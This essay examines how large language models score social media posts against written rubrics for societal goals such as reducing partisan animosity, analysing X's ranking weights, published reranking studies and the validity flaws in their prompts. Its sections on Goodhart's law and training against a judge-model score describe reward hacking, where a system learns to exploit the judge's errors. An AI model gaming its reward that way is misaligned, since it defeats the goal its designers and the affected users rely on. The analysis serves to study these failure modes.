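# Writing societal goals for language models that rank social media feeds

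## What does it mean to give a feed its goal in words?

A social media feed is the list of posts a user sees when opening an app such as Facebook, X or TikTok. Software on the large platforms ranks those posts, and it has mostly done so by what each user seems likely to click, like, share or reply to. Since 2023, researchers have tried writing down a goal for society, such as less hostility between supporters of rival political parties, and having a large language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) score every post against that description. The scores then determine the order of the feed.

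### From candidate posts to an order

X, formerly Twitter, is the usual example because it has published more of its ranking code than other social networks. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces the 2025 version of that code from the finished timeline back to its inputs. When a user opens the For You feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from accounts the user doesn't follow whose posts match the user's apparent interests. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts older than 48 hours. A machine-learning model then predicts 15 probabilities for each remaining post, such as the chance that the user will like, reply to or repost it. The post's score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts first, with advertisements in between.

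A post's score is S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ, where each p is the predicted probability of an action and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, list some of the weights from the company's 2023 release: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Other actions lower the score. In the January 2026 version, these include blocking, muting and reporting, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*.

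An invented example shows how changing the weights can reorder a feed. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of replying to post A, a 1% chance of reposting it and a 10% chance of liking it. For post B the chances are 0.5%, 3% and 30%. With the 2023 weights, A scores 0.33 and B about 0.25, so A ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to like B. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply weight reduced to 5.0. If the other two weights are unchanged, A now scores 0.16 and B about 0.21, so B ranks first even though the posts and the user are the same. Platforms tend to change their weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*.

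Li and Gao usefully distinguish predicting how a user will react, which can be right or wrong, from deciding how much each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. Every ranked feed therefore already has a goal, expressed as the numerical values given to each reaction.

### Why the numbers were about engagement

An engagement objective is a ranking goal built from predictions of behaviour such as likes, replies and time spent. The practical case for it is strong. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) point out that ordinary use of a platform generates behavioural data in greater abundance than any other source. Each scroll or click becomes a training example for the model that makes the predictions, whereas surveys reach far fewer people. Engagement is also used as a proxy for user satisfaction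 and, ultimately, revenue. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), an account of a study that compared X's feed with its users' own values, the researcher Ziv Epstein says that "engagement is easy to measure".

*Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms*, a September 2023 commentary by Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, describes a long series of other considerations that platforms have added to their feeds. Facebook, for example, surveyed users about particular posts and trained models to rank lower the posts that people dislike but would probably click on. Moderation teams and automated filters remove gore and other rule violations. But most of these additions still concern the individual user's experience, and platforms test any change to the ranking against figures such as daily active users and sessions per day.

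Societal goals fit badly into this arrangement because clicks don't record effects such as a post leaving someone less willing to trust a neighbour who votes differently. If one user replies to a post in agreement and another in fury, the log records both only as replies. Jia and colleagues focused on partisan animosity, meaning negative thoughts, feelings and behaviour towards the other political party and its supporters. They warn that engagement data alone may not reveal this animosity, and that reducing it can even conflict with increasing engagement, since a feed can get more clicks while animosity rises.

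Missing data is only part of the explanation, though. Facebook once asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world and tried pushing down the ones they judged bad. Bernstein and colleagues report that the company cancelled the change because people used Facebook less. Better measurement would not have settled that decision, because the company already had a societal signal and gave it up to protect usage.

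### The proposal to write the goal down

Bernstein and colleagues proposed making societal values direct objectives of the ranking. They argue that existing measures address these values only indirectly. In their view, reducing misinformation is surely good for democracy, but it is a small part of what a thriving democracy needs. They start from the construct, an abstract quality that social scientists define and measure indirectly, through survey questions or codebooks (written instructions that let several people rate the same material and reach the same answers). Social scientists have spent decades making these instruments precise. The commentary's central claim is that the instruments are now precise enough for a machine to use.

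To give a feed a societal goal, designers pick a construct that measures the value they care about, turn it into an automated model, check the model's ratings against human ratings, and add the model to the ranking. Jia and colleagues, some of whom also wrote the commentary, call the result a societal objective function. They tested this on a construct of antidemocratic attitudes with eight parts, one of which is partisan animosity.

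The second step used to take the most work. A programmer could compile lists of forbidden or favoured words, though these easily misjudge ordinary language, or could collect many posts, pay people to label them and train a classifier, then start again for the next goal. A large language model can apply written criteria directly, with no training examples, which researchers call zero-shot prompting, so changing the goal only requires editing the text. Jia and colleagues gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the same coding scheme that two of the researchers had used to rate 405 political Facebook posts by hand. They refined the prompts on 205 of those posts and kept 200 for a final check, but did not train the model on any. They still needed people's labels, but only to find out whether the prompts worked.

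That text is the rubric, the written criteria that a person or a model uses to score a post. The judge model is the language model that reads the post and the rubric and returns a score.

A rubric's score can enter the existing formula as one more term, S = w₁p₁ + … + wₖpₖ − λr, where r is the rubric's score for, say, hostility and λ is its weight. Bernstein and colleagues note that their approach fits the weighted sums platforms already use. In a sum, however, any term can offset any other, so a very hostile post still reaches the top if the model predicts enough replies. In their work on misinformation, Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking in a simulation and found that changing the weights did little to narrow the advantage of posts linking to unreliable sources, and sometimes widened it. A threshold that shrank a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations, which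 take more thought than a like, worked better. This suggests that a well-written rubric can achieve little if predicted engagement can offset its penalty, though the result comes from simulated users and concerns credibility, so it applies to hostility only by analogy.

*Tuning Our Algorithmic Amplifiers* (2023), a plain-language version of the commentary from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is more hopeful. It argues that current feeds fall well short of what they could achieve because nobody has modelled societal values directly, and that a more explicit ranking could improve several outcomes at once. When the group published this claim, it was a conjecture supported by experiments on a single construct.

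Large platforms have begun to bring language models into their feeds. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 code can take labels from Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI, including "slop" and "low quality". If X switches the labels on, they feed into filters and the ranking model. The published code doesn't define any of them. X released much more in August 2026, including weights, but Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that it withheld the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules, saying bad actors would use them to escape detection. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said that Meta is working on merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook and Instagram. So written criteria whose wording no outsider has seen may already influence what very many people read.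 Bernstein and colleagues want the values made public so that people can argue about them.

### Saying what one means

A goal written in words is easier to discuss than a weight of 13.5, but it is also easier to mistake for what it describes. Three ideas from economics and AI research help distinguish the two.

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the thing they want. A visitor who picks the restaurant with the longest queue is using queue length as a proxy for good food. This often works well.

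Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its goal once somebody optimizes it. For example, a call centre manager may notice that the best staff finish calls quickly because they solve problems quickly. If the manager then pays a bonus for short calls, some staff will start hanging up on difficult customers, so average call length will fall but fewer problems will be solved. Facebook's "Meaningful Social Interactions" score, a weighted combination of likes, reactions, comments and reshares, seems to be an example from social media feeds. Facebook adopted the score to encourage conversation between friends, but the change ended up spreading more misinformation. Bernstein and colleagues present this as one value undermining another, but it also fits Goodhart's law because comments and reshares were proxies for meaningful conversation.

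The value specification problem is the difficulty of stating a goal so that a system optimizing the statement does what was meant. Someone who asks a house-sitter to water all the plants every day may come home to a drowned cactus, because the exception seemed too obvious to mention. Bernstein and colleagues write that if people cannot give an AI system an objective that says what they mean, "we are damned to mean what we say". They expect some gap between a value and its measurable proxy however the objective is worded, and they warn that this gap invites reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure.

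### From the goal to a measured attitude, and back

To give a feed a societal goal, designers define the goal as a construct and write a rubric for it. A language model scores posts against the rubric, and the feed uses the scores to order them. The order affects what people see, which may affect their attitudes. Researchers then measure those attitudes to judge whether the feed served the goal. Any one of these steps can fail even when all the others work.

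| Link | What happens there | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Goal to construct | Someone chooses a quality that social scientists can measure | The goal was a healthier democracy, and the construct covers only dislike between parties |
| Construct to rubric | Researchers turn questions about people into criteria for posts | A criterion about emotional language also catches a post about a bereavement |
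| Rubric to model score | The judge model applies the criteria to a post | The model takes sarcasm at face value |
| Model score to feed order | Software sorts by the score or adds it to other terms | The score's weight is too small to move anything |
| Feed order to what people see | Users scroll | A hostile post drops forty places, and the user scrolls that far |
| What people see to measured attitude | Researchers survey the users | The calmer feed leaves their answers unchanged |
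| Measured attitude to goal | Researchers treat the answers as evidence about society | People report warmer feelings towards the other party and behave as before |

A disappointing result at the end of the chain could come from a failure in any link. Jia and colleagues partly addressed this problem by working in stages. They first sorted feeds by the researchers' own ratings, as a stand-in for a hypothetical "perfect" AI, and measured the effect on readers' attitudes. They then compared GPT-4's ratings with the human ones and repeated the experiment with the model's scores. This separates the judge model's errors from failures later in the chain, but it cannot expose a fault in the first two links, because the human raters and the model used the same coding scheme. If the scheme omits something that matters to democracy, both will miss it, and their ratings can still agree.

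### Sorting posts and training a system

How much a rubric's flaws affect the result depends on how the score is used. Jia and colleagues used it in the way that lets flaws affect the result least. They gave each post in a fixed set of existing posts a total score between 8 and 24, and built one version of the feed by placing the posts with the highest antidemocratic scores at the bottom. The scores did not change during the experiment, and no part of the system learned from them.

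Sorting posts by a judge model's score already favours some errors. The score is s = h + e, where h is how harmful a post really is and e is the model's error. Posts at the top of the feed have low scores, some because they are harmless and some because the model underestimated their harm. If h and e vary independently along bell curves of equal width, on average half of the gap between a post's score and the average score is error. The loss is real but bounded, because the proportion stays at half even with more posts of the same kind to rank.

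Training removes that bound. Suppose a platform used the score as a reward and adjusted a system over many thousands of rounds to lower s. The system might be a ranking model that learns which posts to pick, or a language model that rewrites posts before anyone sees them. Lowering e improves the reward exactly as much as lowering h, and may be far easier. If the judge model tends to score politely phrased contempt too low, training will push the system towards polite contempt, including kinds that were rare or absent in the posts researchers used to check the judge. The judge's close agreement with human raters on ordinary posts is little evidence of how well it scores such cases.

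A live feed falls somewhere between the two. Its software may only sort posts, but people keep adding new ones, and those who want an audience can learn what scores well. The Facebook posts in Jia and colleagues' experiments dated from January 2023, before there was a rubric to write for.

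## How is a societal goal turned into a ranking prompt?

Jia and colleagues built their rubric from eight survey measures that other researchers had used on tens of thousands of Americans. They turned the questions about people into criteria for posts. In 2024 a team with some of the same members shortened the prompts and used them on live feeds on X.

### Eight attitudes from one megastudy

The survey measures come from *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro, Chu and colleagues, 2024). A megastudy is an experiment that tests many treatments at once, using the same outcome measures and control groups. The organisers asked academics and practitioners for ways to make American partisans less hostile to each other or more committed to democracy. They received 252 suggestions and tested 25 of them on 32,059 people. They committed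 in advance to three outcomes: partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. They also measured five other attitudes that they considered potentially harmful to democracy. All eight measures use scales from 0 to 100. Jia and colleagues worked from a 2023 draft of the study.

| Attitude | Definition | Survey question to a person (shortened) | What Jia and colleagues looked for in a post |
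|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike for supporters of the other party | How warmly do you feel towards them? | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Should your party refuse to accept elections it loses? | Support for such practices; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
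| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violence against supporters of the other party | Is violence by your side justified if the other party wins more races? | Support for such violence; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic practices to elect one's own side | How would you vote if your party's candidate said the party should reject election losses? | Support for such candidates; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration |
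| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Resistance to working across party lines | Would you like to see the two parties' representatives work together? | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Can you trust most people? | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with supporters of the other party | How comfortable are you having close friends among them? | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; events that damage communities |
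| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Scepticism of facts that favour the other party's worldview | Did the other party's president win lawfully? | One-sided facts, or a political stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration |

Three of the survey questions in Jia and colleagues' list seem to be paired with the wrong attitudes. For example, the question about trusting most people appears next to opposition to bipartisan cooperation.

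They chose this construct because it was broad, because a very large study had just tested it, and because they preferred borrowing from political scientists to inventing their own. They don't claim that it is the only construct that matters or that its measures are perfect. The study shows that people's answers can change. Of its 25 treatments, 23 reduced partisan animosity, six reduced support for undemocratic practices and five reduced support for partisan violence.

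The results from Voelkel and colleagues give less support for treating the eight attitudes as one thing. They compared 200 treatment effects (25 treatments on eight outcomes) to see which attitudes moved together. Support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence were clearly distinct from partisan animosity, and different treatments generally worked best on them. The other five attitudes tended to fall when animosity fell. A designer who adds all eight into a single score therefore combines attitudes that can change independently.

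### From people to posts

Voelkel and colleagues asked people about their own attitudes, such as whether they felt uncomfortable about having Republican friends. A feed contains posts, which don't have attitudes, so Jia and colleagues decided to rate each post by how much it would promote a given attitude in its readers.

A survey answer is one person's report of their own state of mind, whereas a post's rating is the coders' prediction of how the text will affect many people, made without seeing any of them. Survey researchers also fit the question to the respondent, asking Democrats about Republicans and Republicans about Democrats, but a post gets the same score whoever reads it. For example, a post calling Republican senators cowards may make some Democrats feel colder towards Republicans, others feel sorry for the senators, and a Republican feel colder towards Democrats.

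To make the forecast workable, the researchers looked for features of the text. They took some from the megastudy's definitions and added others while developing the coding scheme. One addition, "emotion or exaggeration", became part of the criteria for all eight attitudes. For partisan animosity, a post scored 1 if it contained neither name-calling nor emotion or exaggeration, 2 if it contained one of them, and 3 if it contained both. For example, an announcement that the Senate will vote on a farm bill on Tuesday would score 1. A post calling the bill the worst thing ever to happen to farmers would score 2, and one adding that the crooks in the other party wrote it would score 3.

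"Partisan animosity" can mean an attitude that a person holds, an effect that a post has on its readers, or something that a post expresses. These often occur together, but not always. If a poll finds that most supporters of the other party call people like the reader immoral, a calm report of the result expresses no hostility of its own but could still make the reader angrier. A post that repeats an insult to condemn it contains name-calling but might make readers less angry.

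The 2023 coding scheme mixes what posts express with how they affect readers. For social distance, coders counted events that damage communities or reduce trust, with a mass shooting as the example. A plain news report of a shooting expresses no wish to avoid supporters of the other party, so it belongs in the scheme only if the scheme is about effects on readers. By contrast, coders can identify partisan name-calling in the text without any theory of how posts affect readers.

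The megastudy provides no evidence for this step, because it tested whether people's answers about themselves could be changed, not whether name-calling on Facebook makes readers more hostile. Jia and colleagues' own experiments are relevant to that question, but they tested whole feeds rather than the separate criteria.

### Rating 405 posts by hand

The posts came from CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that let outsiders monitor public Facebook posts. Jia and colleagues gathered 10,000 posts from political pages and sampled the 405 across different levels of engagement. Posts in the set had between 24 and 92,520 interactions.

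Two members of the team rated every post on all eight attitudes, giving 1 for no sign of the attitude, 2 for some and 3 for a strong presence. The total score was the sum of the eight ratings, so a post with no sign of any of the attitudes scored 8.

They then checked whether they had applied the scheme in the same way, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

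An alpha of 1 means the coders always agreed, 0 means they agreed no more than chance would produce, and a negative value means they agreed less than that. For the total score, alpha was .895, so the coders disagreed about a tenth as much as chance would have produced. For single attitudes, alpha ranged from .697 for partisan violence to .889 for partisan animosity.

Alpha corrects for chance agreement, which would have inflated a simple percentage. In the 200 posts kept for the final check, on average 79% of the ratings were 1s, and two people rating at random in roughly those proportions would still agree about two times in three.

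The two coders' agreement is good evidence that they used the scheme consistently. But they had written it together and presumably shared an understanding of what counted as exaggeration, so their agreement is weaker evidence that a stranger would use it the same way. It is not evidence that the posts they rated highly would make anyone less democratic.

Adding up the ratings is also a choice, because it gives every attitude the same weight. One extra point for support for violence counts as much as one extra point for social distrust. In practice, some attitudes counted for less because they were so rare. The coders gave 99% of the 200 test posts a 1 for undemocratic practices, and 99% a 1 for undemocratic candidates. Because these two ratings were nearly always the same, they hardly affected the order of the posts. They cover the attitudes most directly concerned with elections and courts,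 so the name "antidemocratic attitudes" suggests more emphasis on them than they had in the total score.

### The 2023 prompts

Jia and colleagues wrote one prompt for each attitude. It contained the attitude's name, the megastudy's definition, the factors from the coding scheme, an explanation of how the factors corresponded to ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and finally the text of the post. GPT-4 returned a rating and then a short reason for it. It produced 3,240 ratings for the 405 posts, which the researchers summed the same way they had summed their own.

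The prompts for four attitudes (partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisanship, social distrust and biased evaluation of facts) list two factors, and the model must count how many are present. The other prompts list three factors and have more complicated rules that leave some combinations without a rating. The prompts for opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust list the same two factors, so the model can distinguish these attitudes only by their names and definitions.

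The prompts are much like the instructions one would give a new research assistant, and political scientists can see where each criterion came from. The drawback is length, since every post needs eight readings, each with its own definition and rules. That was manageable for a fixed set of a few hundred posts, but on a live feed the user has to wait for the readings to finish.

### A yes-or-no version for X

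Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved the method to X in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 American users during the 2024 presidential campaign, described in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* later published the study as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each batch of about 35 posts from X, sent it to the researchers' server and displayed the posts in the order the server returned. The researchers had about three seconds to rerank each batch.

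The researchers first identified the political posts, using a broad definition from the Pew Research Center that covers officials and activists, social issues, news and current events. Sending every post to a large model would have been slow and expensive, so they had GPT-4 label 50,000 posts as political or not and trained a much smaller model on 45,000 of those labels. Posts that the small model classified as non-political kept their place in the feed.

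The political posts then went to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and faster model than GPT-4, with eight new prompts. The one for partisan animosity begins "Do the following messages express partisan animosity?" and defines the term as dislike for opposing partisans. The rest of the prompt contains only formatting instructions and up to ten posts. The model returned a yes or no for each post in the batch, so ten political posts needed eight requests instead of 80.

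A comparison of the two sets of prompts shows several changes:

- The scale from 1 to 3 has gone, and so has the request for a reason. A mild sneer and a furious tirade both count as a yes.
- The lists of factors have gone. Name-calling and emotion, which did so much of the work in 2023, no longer appear as criteria. For partisan animosity, the model has only the definition and whatever it learned about such language in training.
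- Parts of the old lists survive as explanation. The prompt on social distance still mentions terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice, and the one on politicized facts still mentions partial presentation. The mass shooting has disappeared.
- The prompts now concern what a post expresses. In 2023 the human coders rated what a post would promote in its audience, while GPT-4 had to rate "the following message's partisan animosity", which could mean either.
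- One definition differs by a word. In 2023, support for undemocratic candidates meant a willingness to ignore *undemocratic* practices to elect one's own side; in 2024 it meant a willingness to ignore *democratic* ones. Both versions make sense, since one can ignore an abuse or ignore a rule, but they describe different behaviour.

Most of these changes look sensible to me as engineering, and dropping the emotion factor probably brought the prompts closer to the definitions. But the 2024 prompts are a new rubric, and Jia and colleagues measured agreement with human coders for differently worded prompts.

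Piccardi and colleagues scored each political post from 0 to 8 by counting the yes answers. They called a post AAPA, short for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, if it scored at least four. Before the intervention began, about a third of the political posts participants viewed were AAPA, or roughly one in ten of all posts.

A count with a cut-off at four makes it easier for a post to qualify through hostility than through opposition to democracy. The researchers found that undemocratic practices, partisan violence and undemocratic candidates tended to appear in the same posts, and that four others, animosity, distrust, distance and biased facts, also tended to appear together. A post that supports rejecting election results, attacking opponents and electing a candidate who promises both scores 3 if the judge model finds nothing else in it, so it keeps its place. A post with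 animosity, distrust, distance and biased facts scores 4 and moves down, although it contains nothing undemocratic. The first case may be rare, because a call for violence will usually come with some animosity as well, which would raise the score to 4.

Response time also affected the count, because the software recorded a factor as absent if the request took longer than eight seconds. One slow reply could therefore lower a post's count from 4 to 3 and leave the post where it was.

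The study also used the same eight names for its measures of people. In its public data, a participant's support for partisan violence is the average of four answers, on a scale from 0 to 100, to survey questions taken from the megastudy. For a post, GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a single yes or no on whether the post shows such support.

### One score, several orders

Even with a perfect score for each post, a designer still has to decide how the feed uses it. Jia and colleagues built three feeds from the same hand ratings. One sorted antidemocratic posts to the bottom, one kept the engagement order but blurred those posts behind a warning, and one replaced them with more democratic posts. Piccardi and colleagues used their count to move AAPA posts down for some participants and to insert extra ones for others.

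The researchers chose to demote posts rather than delete them. Jia, who worked on both studies, told Northeastern University that the team was cautious about removal because of possible censorship concerns. The number of places a post dropped was its position × its score × 10. A post in fifth place with a score of 4 dropped 200 places, and since the median participant viewed 94 posts a day, most people would never have reached it. But if positions count from the top of the feed, a post in first place with a score of 8 dropped only 80 places and ended up well above the lower-scoring post. When two posts start from the same position, the one with the higher score drops further, but when they start from different positions it may not, so X's original ranking still strongly affected which hostile posts people could find.

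A platform would more likely subtract λ times the rubric score from its engagement score, as in the weighted sum described earlier. The larger λ is, the more engagement the platform gives up to avoid one point on the rubric. In an invented example, post A has an engagement score of 10 and a rubric score of 6, post B has 7 and 3, and post C has 5 and 0.

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
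| λ = 0.5 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | A, B, C |
| λ = 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5 | C, B, A |
| Move posts scoring 4 or more to the bottom, sort the rest by engagement | 10, moved down | 7 | 5 | B, C, A |

The posts are the same in every row, and the judge model has made no mistakes. Intermediate values of λ give other orders, with A, C, B at 0.75 and C, A, B at 0.9. In total, this one set of scores produces five of the six possible orders.

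The weight and the cut-off also differ in how they penalize hostility. With a weight, each point on the rubric lowers a post's ranking score by the same amount, and engagement can offset the penalty. With a cut-off, the first three points have no effect, but a post loses its place at the fourth, however popular it is. Someone who thinks mild partisan sniping is a normal part of politics may prefer the cut-off, while someone who worries about the cumulative effect of many mildly hostile posts has a reason to prefer the weight.

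Experiments can help with this choice by showing how different settings change readers' attitudes and their use of the platform. But they can't determine how many lost replies a small gain in warmth between the parties is worth. Whoever sets λ or the cut-off has to decide that, and the rubric's text doesn't include the decision.

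## Where does the wording part from the goal?

One way to check a rubric is to invent posts and work out what rating its rules give them. The prompts that Jia and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 in 2023 suit this check because the researchers published all eight in full. Some of the rules give no rating at all. Others rate a furious post defending an election much worse than a calm post proposing to overturn it.

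### Posts that no rule covers

Four of the eight prompts use three factors. A post can contain or lack each factor, which makes eight combinations per prompt and 32 across the four prompts. The rules, read literally, give a rating for only 16 of them.

In the prompt for undemocratic practices, the factors are support for such practices, partisan name-calling, and emotion or exaggeration.

| What the post contains | Rating |
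|---|---|
| None of the three factors | 1 |
| Name-calling, emotion or both, but no support for undemocratic practices | 2 |
| All three factors | 3 |
| Support for undemocratic practices alone | No rule applies |
| Such support with name-calling or emotion, but not both | No rule applies |

A post that supports undemocratic practices therefore gets a rating for that support only if it is also insulting and emotional. The prompt for partisan violence has the same rules. A calmly worded post that argues for beating up the other party's canvassers gets no rating for supporting violence, but a furious post about potholes gets a 2.

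This is probably a slip, because the prompt for undemocratic candidates does give a 2 for support alone. But the rules for undemocratic practices are the same in the paper's main text and its appendix, so the slip isn't a copying error in the appendix.

The prompts for undemocratic candidates and social distance have different gaps. The social distance prompt uses three factors: terms that increase distrust, insecurity, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; and events that damage communities, such as a mass shooting. A plain report of a shooting contains only the event, so no rule applies to it. If a victim's mother writes in grief that the gunman is a monster, without mentioning a party, her post arguably has all three factors and gets a 3, the highest rating for resistance to personal contact with supporters of the other party.

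GPT-4 had to return a number for every post, so in the uncovered cases it had to choose one without a rule.

### Two posts scored by hand

Suppose a party has narrowly lost an election for governor. One of its supporters writes: "Our candidate lost by 6,000 votes. He has asked the legislature to set the result aside and appoint him, and it should do so on Tuesday." The legislature tries and fails. A supporter of the winning party writes: "Those traitors across the aisle tried to throw out the election and make the loser governor. I have never been so disgusted in my life."

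The table gives each post's ratings under the 2023 rules. These ratings come from applying the rules by hand, and GPT-4's could differ.

| Attitude | Calm call to overturn the election | Angry condemnation of the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 1 | 3: name-calling and emotion |
| Support for undemocratic practices | No rule applies, so 1 to 3 | 2: name-calling and emotion without support |
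| Support for partisan violence | 1 | 2: name-calling and emotion without support |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 2: support alone | No rule applies, so 1 to 3 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | 1 | 3: name-calling and emotion |
| Social distrust | 1 | 3: name-calling and emotion |
| Social distance | 1 | 3: a hateful term, emotion and an event that lowers trust |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 2: a political stance on a controversial issue | 3: the same, with emotion |
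| Total out of 24 | 10 to 12 | 20 to 22 |

A feed that puts the lowest scores first would show the call to overturn the election near the top and the condemnation near the bottom. The angry author also gets a 2, meaning "some presence", for supporting undemocratic practices and partisan violence, although the post attacks those practices and doesn't mention partisan violence.

Readers could dispute one entry in the table, which counts the failed attempt as an event that lowers trust but not the proposal before it. The calm post could score as much as 14 if both count, and the angry post could score as little as 18 if neither does. In either case, the two posts' scores differ by at least six points.

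Emotion lowers a post's rank considerably, even without an insult. Suppose a campaign page announces that a volunteer has died and everyone is heartbroken. The post contains emotion and no other factor, which is enough for a 2 on six of the eight attitudes. No rule covers the other two, so the total is between 14 and 18. The announcement would rank below the call to overturn the election.

### What the coders seem to have done instead

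People who rate posts by hand can ignore a rule that gives a silly answer, and Jia and colleagues seem to have done so with their own scheme. Under their written rules for undemocratic practices, a post with any name-calling or emotion can't get a 1, yet they gave a 1 to 99% of the 200 test posts. They evidently found name-calling or emotion in far more than 1% of the posts, because about 27% of their ratings for the six more common attitudes were above 1.

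GPT-4, which had only the text, gave the same rating as the coders on 72.5% of posts for undemocratic practices and rated more than 50 posts higher than they did. The researchers attribute the poor result to rarity, since it is hard to calibrate a model on an attitude that almost never appears. But support for undemocratic candidates was just as rare, and GPT-4 matched the coders on 97.5% of posts for that attitude. One relevant difference is that the prompt for practices assigns a 2 to emotion without support, while the prompt for candidates sets no rating for it.

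The wording therefore seems to explain much of the difference. It may not explain all of it, because the older GPT-3.5 showed a smaller difference with the same prompts, matching the coders on 81.5% of posts for practices and 88.5% for candidates.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the construct it is named after. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) applied this idea from the social sciences to computer systems that make decisions about people. They argue that many of the harms people blame on unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization, the procedure that turns the construct into a number.

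One of their examples is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit. The system measured a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived within a one-month window. Someone who earned £1,000 a month and was paid on 30 March and 29 April could have both payments in the same window. The system would then record a monthly income of £2,000 and reduce the benefit, even though it had correctly added up real payments.

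The 2023 rubric has a similar problem. It measures support for undemocratic practices but has no rating for calm support. This is a serious failure of content validity, the term measurement researchers use for whether a procedure captures all the relevant parts of a construct, because people who want to set aside an election often have good reason to argue calmly and in legal terms.

Discriminant validity concerns what else gets into a score. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), a paper on bias in ranking algorithms, phrases the question as "What else is the measurement capturing?" Here, the score also captures tone. The coders presumably added "emotion or exaggeration" to the criteria because hostile posts tended to be emotional, but most political posts may well be emotional too. If the same criterion counts towards several scores, their total could mostly measure tone, just as a doctor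 who scored eight lung diseases and counted the same cough towards each would get a total that mostly measured coughing.

The usual evidence for a judge model is its agreement with human raters. This agreement tests convergent validity, which is whether a measure matches other measures of the same construct. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that research on language models as judges relies heavily on this test, even though the human ratings may be invalid themselves. High agreement on the total score can't show that tone belongs in it, because the coders counted tone too.

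### Interchangeable attitudes

Giving a 3 to any post that supports undemocratic practices, even a calm one, would fix the most obvious gap. The call to overturn the election would then score 12, but the announcement of the volunteer's death would still score at least 14. This is because open support for discarding an election adds two points to one attitude, while emotion adds one point to each of six.

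Every point counts the same in the total, so several weak signs of hostility can outweigh one clear attack on democracy. Equal weighting might be reasonable if the eight attitudes were all measures of one underlying quantity, but they differ in kind and in seriousness.

The cut-off of four yeses that Piccardi and colleagues used on X has a similar weakness, since one serious factor can't move a post down alone. A reading by hand against their 2024 prompts gives the calm call to overturn the election only three yeses, so it keeps its place. The yeses are for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates, and biased evaluation of facts, the last because its prompt still mentions taking a political stance on a controversial issue.

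The angry condemnation also gets three, for partisan animosity, social distance and biased evaluation, but its count could more easily rise to four. GPT-3.5 Turbo might misclassify disgust with one party as distrust of people in general, or as unwillingness to work with that party. Either error would push the post far down the feed. The calm post could reach four if the model labeled it as opposing bipartisan cooperation, but nothing in it resembles general distrust.

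The same study provides some evidence on whether each yes should count equally. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues compared the share of political posts in a participant's feed that showed each factor with that person's feelings towards the other party at the end of the study. Three factors predicted colder feelings: partisan animosity, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and biased evaluation of facts. The estimate for opposition to cooperation was about twice the estimate for animosity.

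This is weak evidence against treating the factors as equal, because the ranges of uncertainty are wide and overlap, and people whose feeds contained more of one factor may have differed in other ways. The analysis also measured only warmth between the parties. A post that persuaded readers to accept a stolen election without making them dislike anyone would not affect that measure, so a designer who set the weights from these results might not penalize it.

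### When anger is justified

Jia and colleagues concede that "anger and other negative emotions may be appropriate in the face of injustice", and that protest is a critical part of political life. This is a serious problem for their rubric, because none of the eight prompts has a factor for whether an accusation is true or whether the anger fits what happened. If a legislature has just tried to discard a voter's ballot, the voter has reason to be furious, and the fury can help other people judge how serious the attempt was. People who have lost something also seem more likely to write angrily than people who stand to gain from the loss, so the penalty for anger could fall hardest on those with a genuine complaint.

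Defenders of the rubric can answer part of this objection. The coders were rating what a post promotes in its audience, and even a deserved insult can make readers hate the other party. On that view, the angry post's 3 for partisan animosity may be correct, and society may be better off if fewer people see the post. But the 2s for supporting undemocratic practices and violence are mistakes whatever one thinks about anger.

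Jacobs and Wallach distinguish disagreements about how to measure an agreed construct from disagreements about what the construct should be. They treat the second kind as a debate about values, and they want people to have that debate openly instead of hiding it in mathematics. The mistaken 2s belong to the first kind, and a better rule would remove them. Whether warranted anger should count against a post is a disagreement of the second kind, so a more precise definition of "emotion or exaggeration" wouldn't settle it.

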